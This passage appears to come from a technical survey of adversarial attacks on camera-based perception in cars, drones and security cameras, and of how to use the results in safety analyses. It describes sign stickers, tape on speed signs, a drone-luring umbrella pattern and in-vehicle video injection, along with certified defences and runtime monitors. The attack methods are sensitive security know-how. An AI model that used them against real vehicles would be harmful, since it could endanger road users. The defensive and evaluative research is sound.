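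The slow speed probably made the hiding attacks harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the slower car has more opportunities to detect the sign. An attack that failed on the car park roof might therefore succeed on a road. But the tests used only strong daylight, and a pattern that works in sunshine may fail at dusk.

### Cars that remember a sign

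The number of opportunities matters because some cars keep a sign stored after it disappears from view. Wang, Xie and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign stored in every run, even when it had been shown for one second and hidden for 60. C1 had not retained it in any run.

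If an attack works with probability *q* at each of *k* independent detection moments, the chance that it works every time, as a hiding attack must, and the chance that it works at least once, which is enough for an appearing attack, are

$$P_{\text{hiding}}=q^k,\qquad P_{\text{appearing}}=1-(1-q)^k$$

With *q* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, the hiding attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time and the appearing attack about 99.9%. Assuming independence exaggerates the gap, because a pattern that works at one moment will often work at the next. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, both attacks would succeed 50% of the time.

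The success rate also changes with distance. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore divide the approach, of length *d*, into *n* equal stretches and measure the frame-level success *f*ᵢ in each. A car at speed *v* that needs time *t* to store a sign travels *vt* in that time, so each stretch contains *d*/(*nvt*) detection moments. Their system-level measures for hiding and appearing attacks are

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

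They printed the attacks, filmed them outdoors at distances up to 30 metres and ran academic detectors on the footage. They averaged the measures over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table shows the results for the hiding attacks on a stop sign.

| Hiding attack | Average frame-level success | Success with sign memory (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, known network | 56.8% | 6.6% |
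| SIB, known network | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, known network | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, transferred to six other networks | 39.1% | 12.6% |

Zhao and colleagues also designed an appearing attack. It succeeded less often than their hiding attack on individual frames, but much more often with sign memory, at 87.6% against 45.1% on the known network and 64.2% against 12.4% after transfer. They presented one refinement of appearing attacks as a key contribution. When Wang, Xie and colleagues added it to RP2, a simpler attack, average frame-level success rose by 22%, but system-level success had little room to improve and rose from 98.2% to 100%.

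The measures depend heavily on the storage time *t*. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if *t* is one second and about 2% if it is half a second. The parking test shows only that *t* is at most one second in three of the cars.

SysHA also sets no deadline for detecting the sign. RP2 worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, which lowers its score. But a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, so a detection at 7 metres comes too late to stop at the line. Counting only distances beyond 15 metres, with a storage time of one second, raises RP2's success at 30 mph from 15% to 85%. The 85% figure is probably too high, because the old detector in this test may miss even an untouched sign at 20 to 30 metres. Even so, SysHA suits a dashboard display better than a car that brakes by itself, and a safety analyst who used it for braking could seriously underestimate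 a hiding attack.

Sign memory does not explain the results on the four cars very well either. C1 has no lasting memory but resisted every attack. C2 has lasting memory and was the only car that the attacks fooled, so two of the patterns must have hidden the sign throughout the approach. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory a potential major factor in the low success rate. Memory makes signs harder to hide in principle, but differences between the recognition networks probably mattered at least as much here.

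A false sign may work even if it is displayed for only one second. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues studied the threat to driver assistance from "split-second phantom attacks", in which an image appears only briefly. A car that stores what it detects would keep acting on such an image after it disappeared.

### False signs, false lanes and a strip of tape

Later results on commercial cars fit the idea that appearing attacks are easier. Ma and colleagues tested their logo-like pictures on the sign recognition of two leading vehicle brands, using two types of sign in different positions. They report a success rate of 97%, higher than their average of 83.3% across all physical tests. Sign memory could explain that difference. However, their method is newer than the three hiding attacks, so the gap between their 97% and the hiding attacks' 6.67% does not measure the effect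 of memory.

Tests of lane markings showed the same asymmetry, for a different reason. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla running Autopilot software version 2018.6.1 by Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent. The lab first tried to stop Autopilot from detecting a real lane line. It succeeded only with patches around the line that the researchers judged so conspicuous that a driver would notice them.

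The researchers then placed three small stickers on the road at a junction. The car, which was steering itself, detected them as a continuation of its lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. Tencent Keen Security Lab suspects that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lane lines. Such training helps a car follow worn markings, but it may also cause the network to detect a line where there are only three stickers. If so, reducing the rate of missed lanes can increase the rate of false detections, and a safety analysis that counts only missed lanes would show an improvement.

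In the same project, the lab made the wipers start on a dry windscreen by showing a computed texture on a television in front of the car. The researchers had no access to the gradients of the rain-detection network, and each trial on the car's computer took at least a second, which ruled out the slower black-box searches. They used a method that improves 50 candidate patterns at a time. In a digital test, it raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, above a threshold of about 0.25. They could not reproduce that pattern physically, so they ran the optimisation on the car with its camera facing the screen.

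Tesla replied that a television in front of the windscreen was not a situation drivers would face, and that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta. On the lane markings, it said that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be prepared to do so. The second answer partly addresses the problem for driver assistance, provided that the driver notices in time, but it does not apply to a car without a driver. Tesla did not announce a change to the recognition software in either reply.

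McAfee, a computer security company, altered speed limit signs to test the cameras in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both cars had a camera system with the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a major supplier of driver assistance. Four stickers, designed to fool a classifier the researchers had built themselves, made the cars read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The error persisted as the researchers removed stickers one by one. Eventually, a two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 was enough to cause it.

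Using tape to make the 3 on a sign look more like an 8 is closer to forgery than to the adversarial patterns tested in laboratories, although many people who saw the sign did not notice the change. The attacker needed only a strip of tape in the right place, without any optimisation or knowledge of the network. Research on sophisticated patterns may therefore overstate how much skill an attacker needs.

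The researchers also tested the effect on the car's speed. An early version of Tesla's cruise control let a driver set the speed to the detected limit by double-tapping a lever. In the test, the car accelerated towards 85 mph until the driver braked. The attack required a misread sign, a particular software feature and a driver who activated it. In a fault tree, these three conditions would go under an AND gate, with the driver's failure to brake in time as a further condition.

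McAfee informed Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Both showed interest, but neither announced plans to address the problem on the existing platform. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera system handled such cases. McAfee could not fool the latest version in a 2020 vehicle, but described this testing as very limited. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes a company reply that autonomous vehicles would supplement sensing with other sources, such as crowdsourced maps.

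A car that uses map data could reject an 85 mph limit on a residential street. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 13 brands with sign recognition, and found no mention of any source other than the camera for 12 of them. Their tests could not have shown a benefit from maps, because they had put up the signs themselves on a car park roof and no map included them.

### A drone that comes too close

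An error in an object's size can be just as dangerous as an error in which object the camera detects. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that film or follow a person at a constant distance. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. In the attack, the person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern towards the drone. The pattern makes the tracking network draw a box that is too small, so the drone flies closer to compensate.

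In a simple camera model, an object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If the network outputs a box half as large as it should be, the drone approaches until it is at half the intended distance, where the real object looks twice as big. A drone that began 10 metres away would stop at 5. To pull it closer still, the pattern must keep shrinking the box as the umbrella fills more of the image. Xie and colleagues included this requirement in their search because a pattern optimised for one distance may stop working once the drone has moved.

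The researchers first tested the umbrella on a drone they had built themselves, using tracking networks they knew. In every attempt, it pulled the drone close enough for capture, interference with its sensors or a crash. They then used it on the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, three commercial drones whose software they did not know. All three were vulnerable, and the demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed.

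This is strong evidence that the attack works on the whole system, because the researchers measured the drone's behavior as well as the network's output. The attack also causes an error that a simple fault tree might omit. The drone never loses the person and never detects someone who is not there, so a tree with only the basic events "target missed" and "false target" would not include the shrunken box or its effect on the distance. A second distance sensor might catch the error, if the drone has one and uses it during tracking.

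The recent tests on cars and drones come from overlapping research groups. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote the four-car study and the papers on false signs and the umbrella attack. Tests by other groups would be a useful check on the methods and the choice of products, though the overlap does not make the results less credible.

### A home camera and a picture of a dog

Home security cameras use similar software to decide whether to alert the owner. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) studied the Wyze Cam V3 Pro for the security company HiddenLayer. This inexpensive camera recognises people, vehicles, pets, packages and faces on the device itself. It reports a person only if the network's confidence exceeds 0.5.

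The researchers held large printed pictures in front of a person. With a picture of a car, the camera detected a vehicle with a confidence of 0.87 and no person. With a picture of a dog, it detected a pet at 0.74 and a person at 0.45, just too low for an alert. When the researchers digitally blanked out the pictures, leaving the same part of the body covered, the confidence for a person rose to 0.82 and 0.81. The content of the pictures had therefore caused the misses, since covering the body alone would not have.

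Tracey and colleagues warn that the pictures in their current form are not viable for realistic attacks. The effect was inconsistent, and small changes in distance or angle could undo it. The reported confidence scores are from individual examples, not success rates. SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024) reports that both presenters considered the work too impractical to threaten camera owners, despite its subtitle, "Security cam hack turns crooks into dogs".

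The tests used ordinary pictures rather than a pattern computed for this network, so the result is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, although a computed pattern might be just as sensitive to angle. The result also suggests a weakness in ordinary use, for instance when a visitor carries a large object that the camera recognises.

The researchers also made a camera label a person as a package without altering the scene, by using a software flaw to gain full control of the camera and change its settings. Wyze fixed the flaw in the V3 Pro in January 2024, before the researchers could report it. They then found it in the newer V4, released in March, and Wyze fixed it there after their report. These updates closed a way into the device but did not make the network better at recognising a person behind a picture of a dog, so an analyst should not count them as a fix for both problems.

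The risk calculation for security cameras also has to give more weight to attackers. On a road, perhaps one encounter in 10,000 involves an attacker, and ordinary errors may dominate. A burglar alarm exists to detect intruders, who have a reason to avoid detection. Most burglars will not carry a poster, but the share of intruders prepared to attempt an attack is probably much higher than the share among passers-by near a stop sign. A low miss rate for family members and couriers is therefore weak evidence of how often a camera will miss intruders.

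### Evidence of attacks outside research

In its response to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said that in the many years its cars had been on the road, it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research in the report. Tesla was responding to a separate demonstration, in which the lab had taken over the steering with a gamepad, but the statement's wording also covers the lane and wiper attacks. McAfee concluded that an adversary could feasibly use its speed-sign attack to cause harm, but called the work "highly academic at this time".

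Both statements are companies' judgements from 2019 and 2020, not counts of incidents. Tesla's carries some weight because the company can collect data from its cars, but Tesla also had an interest in reassuring customers. More importantly, a manufacturer may not recognise such an attack, because the camera works normally and records no fault. A speed limit misread because of tape looks much like one misread because of dirt, and the attacker may remove the tape before anyone investigates.

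The effect of poor detection is easy to calculate. Suppose that investigators recognise and record a share *r* of all attacks, and that they have recorded none in *N* encounters. The usual 95% upper bound on the attack frequency *a* then becomes approximately

$$a \lesssim \frac{3}{rN}$$

A billion encounters with no recorded attack would support an upper bound of three attacks per billion encounters if every attack were recognised, but only three per million if one attack in 1,000 were. Nobody has measured *r*, the fraction of attacks recognised, in these tests, and it is probably low for attacks that leave no trace in the vehicle. The formula also assumes that attackers will behave as they have in the past, which is doubtful once researchers have published working methods.

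Motives also differ between products. Xie and colleagues point out that drones follow people for law enforcement, but stalkers can use them too. A person followed by a stalker's drone has a good reason to bring it down, and some people under police surveillance will want to do the same. The frequency of attacks on drones would therefore depend on whom the drones follow, and experience with stop signs would help little in estimating it.

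### Product tests as inputs to a fault tree

A fault tree requires both the frequency of attackers and the probability that their attacks succeed. Product tests provide limited evidence for the probability and none for the frequency.

With three runs per combination, the uncertainty is large. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, all three runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)³. This drops to 5% only when *p* reaches 63%, so "0 out of 3" is compatible with an attack that works more than half the time. By the same threshold, three successes out of three are compatible with a success rate as low as 37%. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, because each run already contains many chances for the car to detect the sign. That is plausible for the same sign in the same light, but it gives little reason to expect the same results on other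 days.

The bigger problem is the small number of cars, which repeating the runs would not fix. The attacks fooled one of the four cars. Even if the four were a random sample of all models, the 95% confidence interval for the share of vulnerable models would be about 0.6% to 81%. If one encounter in 10,000 involved an attacker, and the sticker always worked on vulnerable models, that interval would give between 0.6 and 81 expected successful attacks per million encounters. The 6.67% figure looks more precise only because it comes from counting 30 combinations of a few cars and methods as separate pieces of evidence.

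Averaging across attack methods is also wrong because an attacker will use a method that works rather than pick one at random. Against C2's stop-sign recognition, the relevant result is that two patterns succeeded 100% of the time. The four that failed hardly matter to an attacker who can find out which ones work. For the other cars, the corresponding result is zero successes.

Because the paper does not name the cars, an analyst cannot use this distinction. The manufacturer of C2 knows the result and can act on it, but a fleet operator or an insurer cannot tell which car is C2. If they enter 6.67% for every car, the figure is much too low for one and possibly too high for the rest. Withholding the names protects drivers from copycat attacks and probably made it easier for the manufacturers to cooperate, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test on the same model or checking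 whether an update has removed the weakness.

Wang, Xie and colleagues say that their results generalise to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they calculated this share by adding up the sales of all five listed brands, including the decoy. Excluding the decoy lowers the share to between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is. They also assume that one tested model represents every car its brand sold, although a manufacturer may use different cameras and software across its range.

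Software updates limit how long a result stays valid. Engineers can combine years of failure data for a mechanical part because it stays much the same. The Tencent result applies to Autopilot version 2018.6.1 and the McAfee result to the EyeQ3, and combining them with tests on newer cars would mix different systems. An update can remove a weakness, create a new one or bring an old one back, as happened with the software flaw in the Wyze V4. To estimate an attack's current probability of success, an analyst has to repeat the test after each relevant update.

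Old versions also remain in use long after a better one is available. When McAfee published its results, it noted that the vulnerable camera was still in a sizeable share of Teslas on the road and that the newest version would take quite some time to spread. Tracey and colleagues could still exploit a flaw that Wyze had fixed because they had not updated their own camera. An attack's success probability across a whole fleet therefore has to be weighted by the share of owners who have each version.

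## Robustness measurements and defences as safety evidence

Three runs per attack on four cars are too few to estimate the success probability that a fault tree needs. Researchers can attack a network thousands of times on a computer, so robustness measurements are an obvious alternative. The safety claims an engineer can base on them depend on which attacks the researchers tried and whether someone who has studied a defence could get round it.

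### Failure rates estimated by attacking

A 2023 survey in *Artificial Intelligence Review* compared such measurements directly with safety targets. The researchers trained networks on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They ran eight attacks against a range of defences, varying the settings of both to test hundreds of combinations. Some defences changed the images, for instance by adding noise in training or smoothing out fine detail. Others made the network's confidence scores less precise, so that an attacker learned less from them. Each attack had 100 images and at most ten rounds of improvement.

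The researchers defined the failure rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the processing time. They set limits of 10⁻⁹ failures per second where lives are at risk and 10⁻⁶ where any harm is possible, and attributed both to ISO's standards. The worst-case rates under attack were roughly 10⁻¹ failures per second for MNIST and 10² for CIFAR-10. They concluded that every configuration far exceeded the limits. No defence helped against all the attacks, and every defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

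Good evidence shows that these networks are not robust. One attack, DeepFool, could change the answer for 80% of the images with very small alterations. The attacks were short and not provably optimal, so the true worst case is probably worse.

The comparison with safety limits is much weaker, because the failure rate depends on the computer's speed. Suppose a network misclassifies 80 of 100 attacked images in a tenth of a second, which is 800 failures per second. On a computer half as fast, the same 80 errors give 400 failures per second, although the network is no safer. The researchers acknowledge that faster hardware raises the failure rate. They also found that the defences lowered the rate mainly by adding computing time, and only slightly by preventing errors.

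The figure for unaltered images has a similar problem. The researchers put it at roughly 10⁻⁴ failures per second and connect it with an accuracy of 99.96% on MNIST. That accuracy means four errors in 10,000 images, which equals four errors in 10,000 seconds only if the computer classifies one image per second. Taken at face value, the figure also exceeds the stricter limit by a factor of 100,000, so the system would miss that limit even without an attacker.

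The limit is not especially strict either. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per second is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 36 times the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues allowed for their freight train. Their target, however, covers the whole obstacle detection system, while the survey's limit applies to a single network. The survey excludes defences that use a second network to detect attacks, because its position is that each component must meet the requirement by itself.

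### From a success rate to failures per hour

A success rate given an attack has no time in it, so an engineer has to supply the missing quantities. Let *m* be the number of encounters per hour, *a* the share of encounters with an attacker, *s* the probability that the attack makes the system give a wrong output, and *h* the probability that this output leads to an accident. The accident rate from attacks is then

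$$\lambda = m\,a\,s\,h$$

Suppose that a car passes 20 signs an hour, that one encounter in 10,000 involves an attacker, and that one wrong output in 100 leads to an accident. With *s* at 80%, the accident rate is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 160 times a target of 10⁻⁷. A defence that cuts *s* to 8% still leaves the rate at 16 times the target. But if only one encounter in ten million involves an attacker, the undefended network meets the target, with a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The same measured *s* can therefore meet or miss the target, depending on how often attacks occur.

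The survey's researchers argue that the failure rate under attack is also an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, because dust, lens flare or sensor noise could cause the same errors by accident. This holds only for disturbances no stronger than those the attacks could search through. Heavy snow changes an image far more than most of these attacks do, so a network could fail more often in snow than it did in the experiments.

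Robustness measurements are more useful for comparing two versions of a network. If the same attacks, with the same limits, succeed against 80% of images before a software update and 95% after it, the engineer has good reason to investigate, even without knowing *a*. With only 100 images, though, the true value behind a measured 80% could plausibly be between about 71% and 87%.

### Training on attacked images

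Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. At each step, the developer takes a batch of pictures, runs an attack against the current network, and adjusts the network to give the correct labels for the attacked pictures. The next step attacks the adjusted network. With θ for the network's parameters, the developer looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

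The inner search is the attacker's problem described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and the outer search is ordinary training. If the attack takes ten steps, each round of training takes roughly ten times as long.

The 2023 survey included a variant that adds attacked images to the training data with the label "adversarial", so the network learns to reject them instead of reading them correctly. This may not be enough for a stop sign, because a car that rejects the image still has to decide whether to stop.

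The main weakness is that the network learns only about the attacks in *S*. According to the survey, developers must repeat this retraining for each type of attack, because different attacks alter images in very different ways. For example, training against faint changes to every pixel does not expose the network to a bold sticker that covers part of a sign. The inner search is also only as good as the attack it uses, so a stronger attack may later find changes that the training missed.

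After adversarial training, an engineer can report the share of test images on which the listed attacks fooled the network, within a stated limit on how much they altered each image. That share would be a reasonable value for *s* if attackers used only those methods.

### How a certified defence works

A certified defence relies on a proof rather than a search for attacks. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, covers parts of the image with blank squares called masks. The masks lie on a grid dense enough that at least one completely covers the attacker's patch, wherever it is.

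1. The defence classifies the image once with each mask.
2. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
3. If they disagree, it takes each answer that differs from the majority and tests it by adding every other mask in turn to the one that produced it. If the answer never changes, the defence returns it.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

To certify a test image, the developer runs the network on the clean version with every possible pair of masks applied. If the network classifies the sign correctly each time, no single patch of the stated size can change the result.

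The proof relies on one mask covering the patch. The attacked picture is then identical to the clean one under the same mask, so the answer is correct and stays correct when a second mask is added. If all the answers agree in the second step, they must agree on the correct label. If the correct answer is in the minority, it passes the test in the third step. A wrong minority answer always fails this test, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. The proof makes no assumption about the patch's pattern or what the attacker knows.

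*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to photographs of German road signs. Each photograph was 128 by 128 pixels and the patch was 20 by 20, or 2.4% of the area. The defence used 36 masks of 38 by 38 pixels, which gives 666 combinations including single masks.

The method certified almost nothing with an ordinary network. A mask in the middle of a speed limit sign can hide the digits, and without them a 30 looks like an 80. In the smaller of the two networks tested, a mask at the edge of the picture led to an error rate of about 3%, compared with 50% to 59% for each of the four masks over the centre. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the networks on pictures covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre.

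The table scales the results for their larger network, a ResNet-50, to 1,000 signs. The last row comes from patches computed separately for each picture.

| Per 1,000 signs | No defence, ordinary training | Masking, ordinary training | Masking, training with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 992 | 961 | 937 |
| Certified | none | 48 | 600 |
| Correct without an attack but not certified | 992 | 913 | 337 |
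| Wrong without an attack | 8 | 39 | 63 |
| Correct with a computed patch | 766 | 746 | 857 |

Of the figures under attack, only the 600 is guaranteed. Saxena and colleagues computed the patches against the undefended network, so an attacker who designed a patch against the whole defence could probably push the 857 lower, though not below 600. Training with masks is not a dependable defence without the masking procedure, since it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 80.7% but lowered the smaller network's from 76.1% to 70.0%.

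When attacks are rare, the defence adds far more errors than it can be guaranteed to prevent. The defended network makes 55 more errors per 1,000 unaltered signs than the ordinary network. If one encounter in 10,000 involves an attacker, the defence can be guaranteed to prevent at most 0.06 errors per 1,000 encounters, even if every attack on the ordinary network would have succeeded. Under that assumption, the defence is guaranteed to reduce total errors only if attackers are present in more than about 8% of encounters. With the measured accuracies instead, the threshold is 38%.

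This comparison treats all errors as equally serious, but a tracker may correct some of the 55 additional errors in later frames, and an attacker would choose the most dangerous misreading. A designer could also keep the ordinary network for reading signs and use the masking only to trigger a cross-check with a map. Even so, a certified accuracy of 60% doesn't justify replacing a network that reads 99.2% of ordinary signs correctly.

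### What the certificate leaves out

If a sign is 75 centimetres wide and fills the picture, the certificate covers one square sticker up to about 12 centimetres wide. It does not cover two stickers far apart, like those of Eykholt and colleagues, or a pattern around the rim, like that of Ji and colleagues, because no single mask can hide them. Projected light and dots on the lens can also affect too much of the picture for one mask to cover.

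The proof requires every pixel outside the patch to stay the same. Saxena and colleagues inserted their patches digitally, which guarantees this. A real camera blurs the edge of a sticker and computes colours from neighbouring pixels, so the sticker also affects pixels next to it. A slightly larger mask would cover those pixels. But a bright sticker may also make the camera reduce its exposure, which changes pixels across the whole image, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

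The certificates also depend on the developer having a clean version of each test picture and its correct label. On the road, a picture may already contain a patch, and the car can't check whether the clean version would have been among the 60%. *MRCert* (2026) presents what it describes as the first masking-based method to certify a correct answer for a picture that already contains a patch.

Speed is another obstacle. At 20 frames per second, a defence that needs up to 666 classifications per frame may have to run more than 13,000 per second. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use one round of masks instead of two, arranged so that several masks cover each possible patch position. For patches covering 2% of the picture, they report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

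However, the decision rule that Lyu and colleagues describe seems to leave an opening for attackers. If the answers disagree and exactly *k* masks cover the patch, the method returns a class that appears exactly *k* times if there is one, and the majority class otherwise. An attacker could try to design a patch that lets one more mask produce the correct answer, while the remaining masks produce a wrong majority. The correct answer would then appear *k* + 1 times, and the method would return the wrong class. PatchCleanser's second round of masks prevents this. The higher figure should not go into a safety argument until the proof excludes such a case. Lyu and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the size of the patch.

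A car must find a sign before it can classify it, and guarantees for detectors are weaker than those for classifiers. *DetectorGuard* (2021) uses certified recall, the share of real objects that no hiding patch within the stated limits can conceal. In *ObjectSeeker* (2022), the basic measure counts an object as detected even if the detector finds only a tiny part of it. The guarantee is weakest when the patch is on the object, and an attacker can put it in the middle of the object. Certified recall also counts only real objects, so it does not cover appearing attacks, which make a detector report objects that are not there.

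Saxena and colleagues' results on road signs support the claim that, for about 60% of pictures like those tested, no single square patch covering up to 2.4% of the area can change the predicted class if the rest of the picture stays the same. The sampling error with 2,000 pictures is about two percentage points, but they trained each network only once, and the result of another training run might differ by more than that.

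### Monitors for dirt and monitors for attackers

A runtime monitor watches the system in operation and starts a fallback, such as slowing down or alerting the driver, when something appears wrong. It is not meant to make the network robust. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes monitors inside the recognition network from external ones, which examine its inputs, internal signals or outputs.

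Many monitors flag inputs that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network may interpret an unusual image correctly and misinterpret a familiar one, so they recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong answers. Attacks are a particularly hard test because the attacker typically makes a small change to an ordinary scene and can aim to make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues consider such inputs likely to fool generic monitors.

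The camera-health monitor that Aher (2026) describes in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* is a recent example of a monitor built for degraded images. A network estimates the severity *s*ᵢ of twelve problems, including fog, motion blur, glare, noise and a partly covered lens, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Aher combines the estimates into a health score

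$$H=\prod_{i=1}^{12}(1-s_i)^{c_i}$$

where *c*ᵢ is larger for more dangerous problems. For a covered lens, *c* is 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 lowers the score to 0.52, which is in the critical range below 0.6. For image compression, *c* is 0.76, and the same severity gives 0.76, which counts as degraded but not critical. Multiplying the terms lets one severe problem dominate, whereas an average could hide it.

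Aher applied the problems artificially to street scenes at increasing severity and compared the monitor's warnings with a standard detector's performance. Seven of the twelve problems eventually reduced the detector's average precision by at least a fifth. In all seven cases, the monitor warned before this drop, by 0.47 severity units on average. It also warned about the other five problems, which never reduced the detector's performance that much in the test. On photographs of real fog, rain and snow, the monitor identified the weather with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%.

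These experiments did not include an attacker. A patch on a stop sign leaves the image sharp and well exposed, so the health score would probably stay high. Aher lists rolling-shutter distortion and colour-channel failure among the faults that the monitor does not cover, so it might also miss flickering light and interference on the camera cable, which produce similar effects. The monitor could still help against paint on the lens or a strong lamp, because their effects resemble those of dirt and glare.

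Aher's results support the claim that the monitor warns before this detector loses a fifth of its precision, provided that the cause is one of the seven problems that produced a loss that large in the tests and that the real problem resembles the artificial version. To extend the claim to attackers, a tester would have to include the monitor in the attack's optimisation and search for a pattern that causes detection errors while keeping the health score high.

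### False images on the car's network

Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, tested monitors against attackers from the start. Their attacker wants to stop a car safely, for instance to steal its cargo. The attacker takes over a control unit connected to the car's internal network, then sends the driving software false images of a stop sign or red light. The software brakes the car, so the attacker does not need to know how to operate the brakes.

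The attack, which has three versions, targets GigE Vision, a standard for sending camera images over a network. The study used data from a test car with a GigE Vision camera. Each frame travels as a few hundred packets, and each packet holds several rows of pixels.

- In a full-frame injection, the attacker briefly stops the camera and sends complete, prepared frames.
- In a stripe injection, the camera keeps running. The attacker sends false packets with the correct frame number ahead of the genuine ones, which replaces a horizontal strip of the image.
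- In a patch injection, the attacker copies a strip from the previous frame, adds only the sign, and sends the result in the same way.

Peri and Wool first tried passive monitors. Some checked frame numbers and timestamps, which an attacker can copy by listening to the traffic. Others compared the colours or movement in successive frames. These detected full-frame attacks well but did no better than guessing on patch attacks in a large public collection of driving videos.

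Their alternative changes the width of every frame at random. Before each frame, a separate unit sets how many columns the camera leaves out. One random bit gives two possible widths, and three bits give eight, from 1,936 pixels down to 1,922. If a complete frame arrives with the wrong width, the unit raises an alarm.

A false strip or patch does not change the declared width, so it triggers no alarm. However, the pixels arrive as one continuous sequence that the receiver divides into rows. If the attacker's rows are two pixels too long, each row starts two pixels further off than the last. Over the 135 rows that a stop sign needs, the shift grows to about 270 pixels. The sign slants across the image, its colours can change, and the detector usually fails to recognise it.

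With *b* random bits, an injected patch has the right width with probability *p* = 1/2ᵇ. If the attacker needs *r* successful frames in a row, the expected number of attempts is

$$E[N_r]=\sum_{l=1}^{r} p^{-l}$$

Peri and Wool assume that the car must detect the sign continuously for at least 2.58 seconds, about 52 frames at 20 frames per second. To show how strongly the protection depends on this assumption, the table gives the average waiting time for a patch injection, calculated from the formula.

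| Detection time the attacker needs | 1 random bit | 2 random bits | 3 random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame (0.05 seconds) | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 0.25 seconds | 3 seconds | 68 seconds | 31 minutes |
| 1 second | 29 hours | 2,300 years | 2 billion years |
| 2.6 seconds | 14 million years | far longer | far longer |

Three of the four cars tested by Wang, Xie and colleagues stored a sign within a second, so an attacker may not have to keep the sign visible until the car stops. With three random bits, the defence would still be very strong if storing a sign takes a full second, but nearly useless if one frame is enough.

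The waiting times are also shorter for full frames. To allow for delays, the unit accepts either of the last two requested widths, so a false frame passes 75% of the time with one random bit. The formula then gives an average wait of about a week for 52 undetected false frames in a row, instead of 14 million years.

The measurements roughly agree with the theory. Peri and Wool recorded almost 90 minutes of day and night driving. With one random bit, the unit detected 16% to 19% of single false frames, below the predicted 25%. With three bits, it detected 69% to 75%, close to the predicted 77%. Also with three bits, the longest run of undetected full frames lasted 0.2 seconds, and the longest run of recognised signs from injected patches lasted 0.15 seconds. They recorded at five frames per second and converted the durations to 20 frames per second, so these runs were four and three frames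 long. The patch figure comes from only 240 seconds of converted video, which is a short test for a rare event.

The main limit, which Peri and Wool acknowledge, is that an attacker who knows about the defence can listen for the width request, keep one version of the false image for each width, and send the matching one. They exclude this case by assuming that the attacker cannot read the control messages to the camera. That assumption is fragile, because their own full-frame attack sends a control message to stop the camera, and someone who can send such messages may well find a way to read them. They say that encrypting and authenticating the connection would be a more complete solution, but much more complex.

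The frame-width defence supports the claim that an attacker who can alter the video but cannot read the width requests is very unlikely to keep a false sign recognisable for 2.6 seconds. It gives no protection against a false sign beside the road, because the camera sends its image of that sign at the requested width.

### Redundancy across sensors and over time

Peri and Wool also argue that additional sensors would not stop their attack. Many automated systems brake when a single sensor detects a danger with high confidence, so the attacker has to deceive only the camera. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the danger would make real obstacles easier to miss, and radar and lidar cannot read a stop sign.

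Sensors can also check each other without all having a vote on braking. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone represent the parts of a perception system as a graph and add tests of whether their outputs agree. If the camera shows a free road and the lidar shows an obstacle, the test fails, but that failure alone does not show which sensor is wrong. Further tests help to narrow it down, and one of their methods looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results. They tried the monitors in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. In realistic scenarios, some of the monitors detected failures early enough for the car to stop, typically with less than five milliseconds of computation.

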